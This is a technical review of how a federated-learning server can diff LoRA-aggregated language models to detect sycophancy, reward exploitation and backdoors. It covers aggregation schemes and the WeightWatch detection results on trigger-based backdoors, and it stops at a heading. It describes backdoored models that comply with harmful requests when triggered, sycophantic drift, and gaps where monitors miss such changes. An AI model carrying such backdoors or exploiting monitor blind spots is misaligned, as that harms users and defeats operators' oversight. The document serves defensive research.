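# Interpreting aggregated low-rank adapter updates through model diffing

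## What the server holds after federated fine-tuning, and what it can compare

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change, and the server combines these changes into a new version of the shared model. Federated fine-tuning applies this method to a large language model after its main training, for example to adapt it to the requests of the clients' users.

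The organisation that runs the server has not seen the fine-tuning data, but it has copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the two to find out what the fine-tuning changed is called model diffing.

Sycophancy and reward exploitation are two possible changes of particular concern. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and a client can encourage this unintentionally by training on its users' approval. Reward exploitation means scoring well on a training reward or test without doing the intended task. The server often has no access to the cause of either change. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) describes FedRLHF, a federated version of training from human feedback in which clients share only the trained models and keep both the feedback and the reward function.

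### One round of training

The basic recipe comes from Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*. They called it FedIT, for federated instruction tuning, where instruction tuning means training a model on examples of requests and good answers. A round has four steps:

1. The server selects the clients that will take part, since some devices are busy or offline. They start from the current shared model.
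2. Each client freezes the language model and trains a small add-on, the adapter, on its private examples.
3. Each client sends its trained adapter to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages the adapters, typically giving more weight to clients with more data, and begins the next round from the result.

Zhang and colleagues imitated real clients by splitting a public set of instructions, written by employees of the software company Databricks, into ten shards, one per client. Some shards lacked whole categories of task. Clients in such a system push the model in different directions simply because their data differ.

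The adapter in FedIT is a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the weight change needed for a new task has a simple structure, so that a much smaller set of numbers can describe it. They leave a weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, as it is and train two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the scale. An input to the layer first passes through A, which compresses it to r numbers, and then through B, which expands those numbers into an addition to the layer's output. A therefore determines which features of the input the adapter responds to, and B determines what it adds. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially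 behaves exactly like the base model.

In a typical example from *FLoRA* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an attention matrix in LLaMA-7B has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each and 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the matrix. (*FLoRA* describes this as a share of the whole model, but it is the share of this one matrix.) A client that sends B and A instead of the full change sends less than a hundredth of the data.

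### What reaches the server

How much the server can compare depends on what the clients send, and the published schemes differ.

- The server may receive every client's B and A, as in FedIT. It can then compute each client update, meaning the weight change that one participant's training produced, and compare clients with each other. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a defence against malicious clients, depends on this access: a small classifier scores each client's adapter as it arrives.
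- The server may receive only a sum. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides the individual contributions, so the server cannot tell which client supplied what.
- The server may receive only B, because A never changes. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) proposes this under the name FFA-LoRA: A keeps its initial values and the clients train B alone. A server that has the fixed A loses nothing, since multiplying the averaged B by A gives the true mean of the client updates.
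- The server may receive only A. In FedSA-LoRA, the method of *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024), the clients upload A and keep B.

FedSA-LoRA gives the server much less to work with than the other methods do. *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that client i finishes a round with its own model, W₀ + BᵢĀ, where Ā is the average of the A matrices. The server has only the A half of each update, so it has no finished model to run. Under the hypothesis behind the method, A carries general knowledge and B carries what is specific to the client, so the server is also missing the more informative half.

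In the remaining arrangements, the server can compute a complete aggregated update, which is the weight change it applies to the shared model. This update may not equal the mean of the client updates. FedIT, for example, averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products.

The operator must also decide what to compare the latest model with. Comparing it with the original base model shows the change accumulated over all rounds, while comparing it with the previous round's model isolates what the last group of clients contributed. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, give a reason to keep the original as a reference. Small losses of safety behaviour can add up to a large one because each round starts from the result of the one before.

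### Weight differences and singular values

Model diffing works on two kinds of object. The simpler is the weight difference, the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. If one LoRA adapter holds all the fine-tuning, the weight difference is (α/r)BA in each matrix that has an adapter and zero everywhere else. The server can compute it exactly without running the model. For example, Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, so the other weights in their models did not change.

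A complete record of the change is still a very large table of numbers. Singular value decomposition organizes such a table, or matrix, by rewriting it as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. An input that points along a piece's input direction comes out along its output direction, with its length multiplied by the singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

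Take a weight difference with the rows (3, 1) and (−1, −3). Applied to the input (1, 1), it gives (4, −4), which is four times as long. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (2, 2), which is twice as long. The singular values are 4 and 2, and the matrix is the sum of two pieces:

- a piece with the rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2), of strength 4;
- a piece with the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), of strength 2.

The squares of the matrix's four entries add up to 20, and the stronger piece accounts for 16 of that, so looking only at that piece would show 80% of the change by this measure.

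A product BA of rank r has at most r pieces with a strength above zero. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the server therefore has at most 16 pieces to examine instead of 4096. It can find their singular values without building the large matrix. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, splits B into Q_B R_B and the transpose of A into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q have length one and are at right angles to each other. Because the Q matrices preserve lengths, the small matrix (α/r)R_B R_Aᵀ, here 16 by 16, has the same nonzero singular values as the full weight difference.

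The small example also shows a difficulty with aggregation. Suppose one client's update had the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), and another's had the rows (0, 0) and (−1, −3). Each update has a single piece, with an input direction along (3, 1) for the first client and along (1, 3) for the second. Their sum is the matrix above, whose strongest input direction is (1, 1), a direction that neither client's training produced. Averaging the updates instead of summing them halves the strengths but doesn't change the directions. The pieces of an aggregated update therefore shouldn't be read as a list of clients or of what the model learned from each client.

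### Activation differences

The other object is the activation difference. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations, for every word or word fragment. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) writes the difference as Δa = a_ft − a_base, the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's on the same input.

An activation difference reflects the combined effect of all the adapted matrices up to that layer, which is hard to work out from the matrices one at a time. However, it can only be computed for a particular text. The server has no client data, so it must choose its own texts, called probe inputs, to run through both models. If the fine-tuning changed only how the model answers patients who describe their symptoms, probe inputs about cooking may produce only small activation differences.

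### What the model does and what the clients pushed for

An operator may want to know what the shared model now does, or what the clients' training pushed it towards. The two answers are usually similar for a single fine-tuned model, but averaging can make them differ. If one client in a hundred trains its adapter towards sycophancy and all clients are weighted equally, averaging shrinks that client's update to a hundredth of its size, and the shared model may behave as before.

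The clearest demonstration of such a gap comes from image classifiers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, over 100 rounds with ten clients that held very uneven mixtures of classes. The averaged model reached 43% accuracy overall but recognised no cats or deer and only 0.5% of aeroplanes. The experimenters then searched the averaged network for a subnetwork sufficient to recognise each class, and the subnetworks they found for these three classes scored 99.9% or 100%.

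That score on its own is weak evidence, because it counts only pictures of the target class, and a subnetwork that answered "cat" to everything would also score 100% on cats. For a better check, the experimenters trained a new linear classifier on the averaged model's frozen internal features. It did substantially better than the model's own final layer, so the model still contained some of what the clients had learned but did not use it. These were vision networks whose clients trained all the weights, so the size of the effect does not carry over to LoRA adapters on language models. But there too, a test of behaviour could show nothing unusual while the weights still hold something that a client put there.

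The shared model can also do something that no client trained it to do. Oh and Bui argue that clients with biases in different directions can produce a combined model more biased than any of them, though they ran no experiment on this. Averaging the A and B factors separately is a more mechanical cause, because the product of the averages includes one client's B multiplied by another client's A, a combination that no client trained.

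The aggregated update is direct evidence of what the model does, which is mainly what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to release it. The update is only indirect evidence of what the training rewarded, and it becomes more indirect as it combines more clients. An operator needs to know what the training rewarded to tell whether the clients' reward is faulty and will keep producing the same fault in later rounds.

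### What diffing adds to ordinary testing

An operator can learn what the shared model does by running it, except in schemes such as FedSA-LoRA that leave the server without a complete model. The operator can ask the model factual questions, include a wrong opinion from the user, and count how often the model agrees with that opinion. The operator can also give it programming tasks with tests that are easy to cheat and count how often it cheats. Running the same trials on the base model shows whether fine-tuning made either behavior more common.

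Oh and Bui call the loss of safety behaviour in federated systems a "silent failure" because the server cannot inspect the clients' local outputs. This is true of the models that clients adapt for themselves, but it is less of an obstacle for the shared model, which the server can score before and after fine-tuning. The harder problem for the shared model, which Oh and Bui also raise, is that the server often lacks test data that match the clients' fields, so it may be unclear which questions to test the model on.

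Tests detect only the behaviours that someone thought to test for, so a model that has become sycophantic only towards investors describing their own plans could pass a general sycophancy test. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) makes a similar case for examining adapter weights, because a few harmful training examples can weaken a model's safeguards and standard evaluations may miss the result. The change is in the weights even if no one has tested for it. At its best, diffing would point to something unexpected, and the operator could then write a test to confirm it or rule it out.

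Oh and Bui suggest that applying interpretability methods to the aggregated federated model might restore some of the visibility lost to privacy, but they did not try it. No one appears to have published an experiment that diffs an aggregated federated adapter to look for sycophancy or reward exploitation, so the evidence has to come from single adapters, merged models (several fine-tuned models combined into one) and federated safety studies.

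Rane's experiment gives an idea of how much can be learned from a single adapter. He trained 36 adapters for one small language model on 18 datasets from five domains, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier was then tested on identifying the domain of adapters from datasets it had not been trained on. It was right 42% of the time using statistics of the weight difference, 61% using the fine-tuned model's activations on 200 neutral prompts, and 64% using the model's written answers to the same prompts, compared with 20% for guessing.

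Adapters evidently carry information about data that the examiner has never seen. The weight result is the least certain of the three, because once Rane accounted for adapters that shared a dataset, its confidence interval ran from 19% to 64%, which includes chance. His weight statistics also kept the singular values but discarded the singular directions, so it is unclear how much a fuller analysis of the weights would recover. The written answers did at least as well as any internal measure, so diffing is worth the extra effort only if it finds things that the outputs do not already reveal. Each of Rane's adapters was trained on a single dataset, whereas an aggregated adapter combines updates from many clients whose data may have little in common.

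## How FedIT, FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA change the update they combine

FedIT averages the B and A matrices separately, so its aggregated update generally differs from the mean of the client updates. The schemes that correct this also change what the server can learn by comparing models.

### Factor averaging and exact averaging

Suppose that N clients carry equal weight and that client i finishes the round with the factors Bᵢ and Aᵢ. Leaving out the constant α/r, exact averaging gives the true mean of the client updates:

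exact average = (1/N) Σ BᵢAᵢ

Factor averaging takes the mean of each factor first and then multiplies:

factor average = B̄Ā, where B̄ = (1/N) Σ Bᵢ and Ā = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ

Wang and colleagues expanded the second product for two clients. With equal weights it is

B̄Ā = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

whereas the exact average is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Factor averaging gives each client's own update half its proper weight and adds two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. A cross term responds to the input features that one client's adapter picks out, and adds the output that another client's adapter produces. With ten clients the expansion has 100 products, and 90 of them are cross terms.

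For example, suppose client 1 has the column B = (1, 0) and the row A = (1, 0), so its update maps the first input feature to the first output feature. Client 2 has B = (0, 1) and A = (0, 1), so its update does the same for the second feature.

- Exact averaging gives a matrix with the rows (½, 0) and (0, ½), which is half the identity matrix. It has two pieces of equal strength, ½ each.
- Factor averaging gives B̄ = (½, ½) and Ā = (½, ½), whose product has ¼ in all four places. This matrix has a single piece, also of strength ½, with (1, 1) as both its input and its output direction. Neither client trained that direction.

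The input (1, 0) affects only client 1's adapter. The exact average maps it to (½, 0), but the factor average maps it to (¼, ¼), so half of the response appears in client 2's output feature. The input (1, −1) gives (½, −½) under exact averaging and (0, 0) under factor averaging. If client 1 had taught the model to agree with users who state an opinion, and client 2 had taught it to answer programming questions briefly, the factor average would give the model a slight tendency to agree in response to programming questions.

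Wang and colleagues argue that the cross terms become much larger than the real update as the number of clients grows. That depends on how much the clients' factors differ. If every client had the same B and A, each cross term would equal the client update and factor averaging would be exact.

### One update, many pairs of factors

Factor averaging can also go wrong when the clients' updates are identical. Suppose client 1 has B = (1, 0) and A = (1, 0), and client 2 has B = (−1, 0) and A = (−1, 0). The minus signs cancel in the product, so both clients have the same update, which is also the exact average. But the averages of B and A are both zero, so the server would apply no change.

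This happens because many pairs of factors give the same product. For any r by r matrix R that preserves lengths and angles, (BR)(RᵀA) = BA, because R and Rᵀ cancel. The simplest case is reversing the signs of both B and A.

In *FedRot-LoRA*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters during training. Three clients fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters. In one version, every client applied its own random rotation R to its factors before sending them, which left each client's update unchanged. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy was 54%, compared with 95% when the clients aligned their factors before averaging. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it was 32%, compared with 88%. SST-2 has two possible answers and MNLI has three, so the randomly rotated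 versions did about as well as guessing.

### Why the error is usually milder

These examples let the clients' factors differ freely. In practice the server usually sends every client the same B and A at the start of a round, and client i returns B + ΔBᵢ and A + ΔAᵢ. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, expand both kinds of average from this shared starting point. Three of the four terms are the same in both: the old product BA, the mean change to B multiplied by the old A, and the old B multiplied by the mean change to A. Only the products of two changes differ. Factor averaging multiplies the mean ΔB by the mean ΔA, while exact averaging takes the mean of the products ΔBᵢΔAᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

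factor average − exact average = −(1/N) Σ (ΔBᵢ − mean ΔB)(ΔAᵢ − mean ΔA)

Apart from the minus sign, this is the covariance of the local changes to B and A. The error is zero if all clients make the same change to B or all make the same change to A. Halving all the changes cuts the error to a quarter.

Suppose B and A are single numbers that both start at 1. Client 1 raises both to 1.1, and client 2 leaves both unchanged. Averaging the clients' products gives the exact result, (1.21 + 1)/2 = 1.105, while averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025. The true mean change is 0.105, and averaging the factors first understates it by about 2%.

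The shared start also makes the opposite-sign case unlikely. B begins at zero, and the gradient for A is multiplied by B, so the first training step changes only B. For two clients to end up with opposite A matrices, at least one would have to move far from the shared starting values. Wang and colleagues describe FedIT clients as initialising their adapters locally, however, and if each client draws its own random A, the first round can be as bad as the examples above.

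### Measurements of the error

In experiments with three clients, Zhang, Kim and colleagues summed the size of FedIT's error over all adapted layers and averaged it over the rounds. The result ranged from 0.0019 to 0.0104 across five language-understanding tasks. They do not report the size of the update itself, so readers cannot tell whether the error was 1% of the update or half of it.

*Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) plots the error, which was larger after ten local passes through the data than after three, as the covariance formula would suggest. It was also larger in early layers than in late ones, and in the query matrices than in the value matrices. (In a language model's attention, the query matrices help determine which words the model draws on, and the value matrices determine what information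 it takes from them.) The error shrank from round to round. Ma and colleagues write that it "compounds over successive rounds". Both can be true, because each new error, even if smaller, adds to the effects of earlier ones.

Accuracy gives a better idea of whether the error matters. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on mathematical problems with three clients and a single round of averaging, so the exact and factor-averaged models should differ only by the aggregation error. The exact model solved 62.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the factor-averaged model solved 56.9%. For a second language model, Gemma-2 9B, the gap was less than two percentage points. The aggregation error can evidently change what a model does, but the effect varies a lot between models.

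Exact aggregation also does not guarantee a better model. Ma and colleagues compared several schemes on RoBERTa, with 10 of 25 clients taking part in each round. FedIT averaged 76.7%, slightly more than the exact schemes FLoRA (76.0%) and RoLoRA (75.5%).

### Keeping the exact average and letting the rank grow

The exact average is hard to use because it does not fit into a small adapter. Each client update has rank at most r, but the average of N updates can have rank as high as N × r.

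FLoRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, accepts the larger rank. The server places the clients' B matrices side by side and their A matrices on top of each other:

[B₁ B₂ … B_N] multiplied by the stack of p₁A₁, p₂A₂, …, p_N A_N

Here pᵢ is client i's weight. In this product each Bᵢ multiplies only the Aᵢ from the same client, so there are no cross terms and the result is exactly the weighted mean of the clients' updates. The server applies the weights to only one of the two factors, since applying them to both would square them.

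With 50 clients at rank 16, the stacked adapter can have rank 800. For a 4096 by 4096 attention matrix in LLaMA-7B, the stacked adapter's two factors would hold about 6.6 million numbers, or 39% as many as the matrix itself, compared with 0.78% for one client's adapter. The server sends this stack to every client, so each client receives the others' individual adapters.

The clients then add the product to their base weights and start the next round with fresh adapters. The rank of the total change can therefore rise by up to 800 per round and could reach the matrix's full 4096 by the sixth. These are upper limits, and most of the pieces will be weak if the clients learn similar things. But an operator can no longer assume that the total change has at most 16 pieces.

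FLoRA has two advantages for diffing. The latest round's change is the true mean, and the stack still contains each client's block. An operator who keeps only the merged model loses these blocks.

Restarting the adapters may harm training. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar restart on RoBERTa-base, adding each round's full update to the base weights, then initialising new adapters. The average score on six language tasks was 53.5, compared with 84.4 when training continued from the averaged factors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of FLoRA in *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation*. However, Wang and colleagues report better results for FLoRA than for FedIT, so the harm probably depends on the training setup.

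FedEx-LoRA, which Singhal and colleagues propose, keeps a small adapter and stores the rest elsewhere. The server averages the factors as in FedIT and then computes what this leaves out:

residual = (1/N) Σ BᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā

FedEx-LoRA adds the residual to the base weights, which LoRA normally leaves unchanged. The base and the adapter together then equal the exact average, and the clients continue training from B̄ and Ā on the altered base.

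In the example with two clients, the adapter would hold the matrix with ¼ in all four entries. The residual would have the rows (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼), which is a piece of strength ½ along the direction (1, −1). An operator who inspected only the adapter would miss this piece, although it is as strong as the one in the adapter. Comparing the final model with the latest base would also miss it, because the latest base already contains the residuals. To see the full update, the operator has to subtract the original base, from before the first round, and so must keep a copy of it.

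Each residual can have a rank of up to N × r, so the rank of the full difference grows much as it does with FLoRA. Sending the residual also takes a lot of bandwidth when there are many clients. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the server could send only the residual's largest components, which saves bandwidth but means that the shared model again only approximates the exact average.

### Keeping the exact average by limiting what clients train

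Three other schemes avoid the error by ensuring that local changes to B and A are never multiplied together. They keep the rank at r however many clients take part, but clients can no longer train both factors freely.

FFA-LoRA fixes A at random values that the server chooses before training. A LoRA adapter responds only to combinations of the rows of A, so the input directions of the weight difference lie in the span of the same r random directions in every round and for every client. They can still show which of these directions training used most, but the input feature that triggers a behaviour may lie mostly outside that span. The output directions are more informative because they come from B, which is trained.

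In RoLoRA, as Ma and colleagues describe it, the clients train one factor while the other is frozen, then swap the factors' roles in the next round, so averaging is exact in each round. In a round that trains B, the clients can change what the adapter adds to the output but not which input features it responds to. In a round that trains A, the reverse is true. Comparing two successive models therefore shows only one of the two kinds of change the clients would have made. Comparing models two rounds apart covers both, though different clients may have taken part in each round.

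CFLoRA, the method of Ma and colleagues, trains parts of both B and A within a single round. A rank-16 adapter consists of 16 channels, each made up of one column of B and the matching row of A. At the start of the round, the server draws a random mask that assigns each channel to one of two groups, and all clients use the same mask. In the first group, the clients train the column of B and freeze the row of A, and in the second they do the reverse. No channel changes in both B and A, so every product ΔBᵢΔAⱼ is zero, including those between different clients, and averaging the factors gives the exact average of the clients' updates.

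Ma and colleagues found that CFLoRA worked best when it trained B in about nine out of ten channels, averaging 79.7% compared with 76.7% for FedIT. Training B in every channel, which comes close to FFA-LoRA, lowered the average to 75.3%. An operator who diffs successive rounds should keep the masks, because a channel's row of A may be unchanged only because the mask froze it.

CFLoRA also lets clients with less memory train only some of the channels. Such a client starts from a copy of the shared model without the other channels. The server still averages all clients' changes exactly, but these clients trained theirs on a model that behaves differently from the shared one.

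In all three schemes, "exact" means that the server applies the true mean of the updates it received. Without the restriction, the clients might have trained different updates.

### Approximating the average at the original rank

FedRot-LoRA keeps factor averaging but reduces the mismatch between the clients' factors. After local training, each client rotates its factors to bring them closer to the previous round's shared factors, matching A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. The rotation leaves each client's update unchanged, so a server that receives the individual factors can still compute it correctly. Clients can also apply only part of the rotation, which helps early in training, when the shared factors are still unreliable.

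In the three-client experiments, the error was 9 to 27 times smaller with FedRot-LoRA than with FedIT. Part of this difference may come from the learning rate, since higher rates tend to produce larger local changes. On two of the five tasks, the best settings that Zhang, Kim and colleagues found for FedIT used a learning rate four times as high as for FedRot-LoRA. On the three tasks with equal learning rates, the error was still 9 to 16 times smaller. With 50 clients, FedRot-LoRA averaged 87% accuracy and FedIT 77%.

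FedRot-LoRA allows rotations but not reflections. At rank 1 this makes any adjustment impossible, so the method could not repair the opposite-sign example. At rank 2 it could undo a reversal of both channels, which is a half turn, but not a reversal of only one.

In FlexLoRA, which Zhang, Kim and colleagues use as a comparison, the server computes the exact average of the clients' updates and truncates it to rank r, keeping the components with the largest singular values. Nguyen and colleagues propose FLoRA-NA, in which the server weights the clients' factors so that the product of the combined factors is as close as possible to the exact average.

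An adapter of rank r cannot fully represent the exact average if the clients have learned enough different things. In the first example, the exact average has two equally strong components, and a rank-1 adapter has room for only one. Its error, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries, is therefore at least ½. Ordinary factor averaging reaches this minimum, and so does an adapter that keeps client 1's half-strength update and drops client 2's. A small error means the adapter is close to the exact average, but the size of a large error does not show whether the adapter mixes the clients together or leaves some of them out.

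### Schemes that give the server only part of the update

In FedSA-LoRA, clients send the server only their A matrices. The server can still compare the average of these matrices with the initial A to see which input features the adapters have learned to respond to.

How much this would reveal about the clients is uncertain. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* uses a formula for a simplified linear model to support its claim that A holds general knowledge. In the formula, the best A depends on the change that the client's data require, but not on the distribution of the client's inputs, so clients with different aims should learn different A matrices. In the accompanying experiment with three clients, the A matrices were more alike than the B matrices. But two clients can represent the same update with different factors, so similar factors reliably indicate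 similar updates only if the clients started from the same values and stayed fairly close to them.

In *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026), clients train adapters on both the query and the value matrices but send only the value adapters, because training the value matrices alone reached a target accuracy in 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer rounds than training the query matrices alone.

The server can then build a working model from the base and the averaged value adapters, but no client uses that model, since each client adds its own query adapter. A diff would show changes in what information the model passes between words but miss changes in which words it attends to. If a client's model had become sycophantic by attending more to the user's stated opinion, much of that change could be in the query adapter, which the server never receives. The server also averages the two value factors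 separately, so the cross terms remain, although Singhal and colleagues found a smaller error in value matrices than in query matrices.

### From the shared model back to the clients

Subtracting the original base from the shared model gives the exact change in its weights, whichever scheme produced it. In a FedIT model, that change includes the cross terms, which affect the model's answers like any other weights. An operator who wants to know what the model does can therefore diff it without knowing how the server combined the adapters.

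How well the operator can infer what the clients' training changed depends on the scheme. After FedIT, a direction in the weight difference may come from a cross term. Later rounds may make this inference harder, since clients start from a model that already contains the cross terms and their training may partly undo them.

A server that receives each client's factors can avoid much of this by computing the exact average and examining that, even if it deploys the factor average, because the exact average is the better record of what the clients trained. It can also divide the size of the difference between the two averages by the size of the exact average to get the relative error, which the published measurements leave out.

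A server that receives only the sums of the factors cannot do this. Suppose that B and A are single numbers. If one client has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = −1 and A = −1, each client's update BA is 1. If they have B = 1, A = −1 and B = −1, A = 1, each update is −1. The factors sum to zero in both cases, so the server cannot tell whether the updates were 1 or −1. Noise that clients add to the factors for privacy would make the sums even harder to interpret.

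An exact scheme gives the server the true mean of the client updates, although each client's share of it shrinks as more clients take part. The mean does not identify the individual updates. Half the identity matrix came from two clients with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but two clients with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and updates of the same strength, would have produced the same matrix.

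## Reading behaviour from the largest singular directions of a weight difference

If a few components of the singular value decomposition of a weight difference account for most of the effect of fine-tuning, an operator could examine only those.

A simple case suggests why the largest singular directions might correspond to behaviours. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) considers a single matrix that gradient descent trains repeatedly on one fixed input. Each step changes the matrix by a column vector times the transpose of that input, so the total change has rank one, with the training input as its input direction. Real fine-tuning uses thousands of examples, but those that produce similar activations and need similar corrections should add up to a component with a large singular value, which might correspond to a behaviour.

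### Monitoring the changed directions

WeightWatch, the method of Zhong and Raghunathan, needs the weights of both models but none of the fine-tuning data, which matches the position of a federated server. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices, the output projection of the attention block and the down-projection of the feed-forward block. These two matrices write directly into the vector that passes from layer to layer.
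2. Find the 20 strongest pieces of each difference and keep their output directions, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For every token (a word or word fragment), compute the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.
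4. Flag any later input that contains a token outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The widening in step 4 may let a second input of the same kind pass unflagged, so the operator has to act on the first alert.

The false-alarm rate falls as the recorded range grows. After n − 1 normal inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new low in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new high. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and WeightWatch skips the last three, which leaves 1,160 directions across the other 29. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 5%. The experiments kept separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's tokens, which doubles the limit to about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because an unusual input tends to set records in many directions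 at once.

For federated adapters, the "top 20" includes every singular direction of a rank-16 adapter. The cut-off excludes directions only when the rank grows past 20, as it does with FLoRA. Schemes that adapt only the query and value matrices, such as FedLoVA, leave both of the matrices in step 1 unchanged. WeightWatch would find nothing there, and an operator would have to modify it to examine the matrices that did change.

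### Detection rates

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch mainly on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic". Some models came from LoRA training, some from training all the weights, and some from reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
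|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | a statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | discussion of OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
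| All weights | either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | one phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% detection, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. They attribute its lower score to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with three rare triggers, WeightWatch still flagged only 53% of prompts and 70% of answers, so common words are at most part of the explanation. (The retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clean.)

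Looking at separate directions helps detect triggered prompts. On the five models trained on poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging inputs by the overall size of the activation difference. This caught between 12% and 97% of the triggered prompts, depending on the model, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on every model. The models had learned both safety behaviour and the backdoor from the feedback, and either can produce a large activation difference, but separate directions can distinguish between them.

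In one of these models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an operator who examined only the strongest direction would have missed it.

Subtracting the base model's weights matters too. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the singular directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection rates on the same five models ranged from 7% to 100%, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary chats.

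They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. WeightWatch flagged 91% of one model's answers about Harry Potter and 95% of another's answers to harmful requests. For the third, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged 36%.

For this third model, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations as the model ran. The model had answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards. With the directions removed, it answered 56.2% correctly, recovering about 77% of the loss. This required looser thresholds, which also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that these directions helped cause the behaviour. The same intervention largely failed on the Harry Potter model, which named R. L. Stine as the author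 of the books after the directions were removed.

### What the directions revealed about unknown training

The experimenters knew what they were looking for in the backdoor tests, but the operator of a federated server usually doesn't. The analysis of three widely used chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) is therefore a closer comparison. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. A language model then summarised ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words, and the experimenters counted keywords in the summaries.

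Emoji were mentioned in 26 summaries for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen ranked first on both measures, but the summary counts did not reflect the large gap between OLMo and Llama. More summaries mentioned steps for Llama and Qwen than for OLMo. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Llama used the word "first" in 70% of its answers, Qwen in 77% and OLMo in 30%.

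All three models had directions linked to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, and the experimenters found that about 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the same data, yet no summary for OLMo mentioned politics. The number of directions therefore doesn't show how common a subject was in training. It may depend more on how much the model had to change to learn the subject.

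Many of the summaries were vague. About half the summaries for OLMo and Llama, and two thirds for Qwen, included the word "multilingual", and many described only punctuation or word fragments. Some directions seem to mix several functions. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the others covered programming, Japanese and history, so the short summary left politics out. The published keyword counts include no term for flattery or agreeing with users, so it is unclear from them whether the method would detect a sycophantic model.

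WeightWatch finds directions in the weights but relies on conversations to interpret them. In *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a summary of the work, Zhong and Raghunathan say they could neither prove nor disprove that the three chat models had backdoors, because the triggers might not occur in the million conversations. A server that uses WeightWatch to learn what its clients taught the model therefore still needs suitable probe inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan also note that the method assumes singular directions are the right units of analysis and cannot separate features that share a direction.

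### Stable rank

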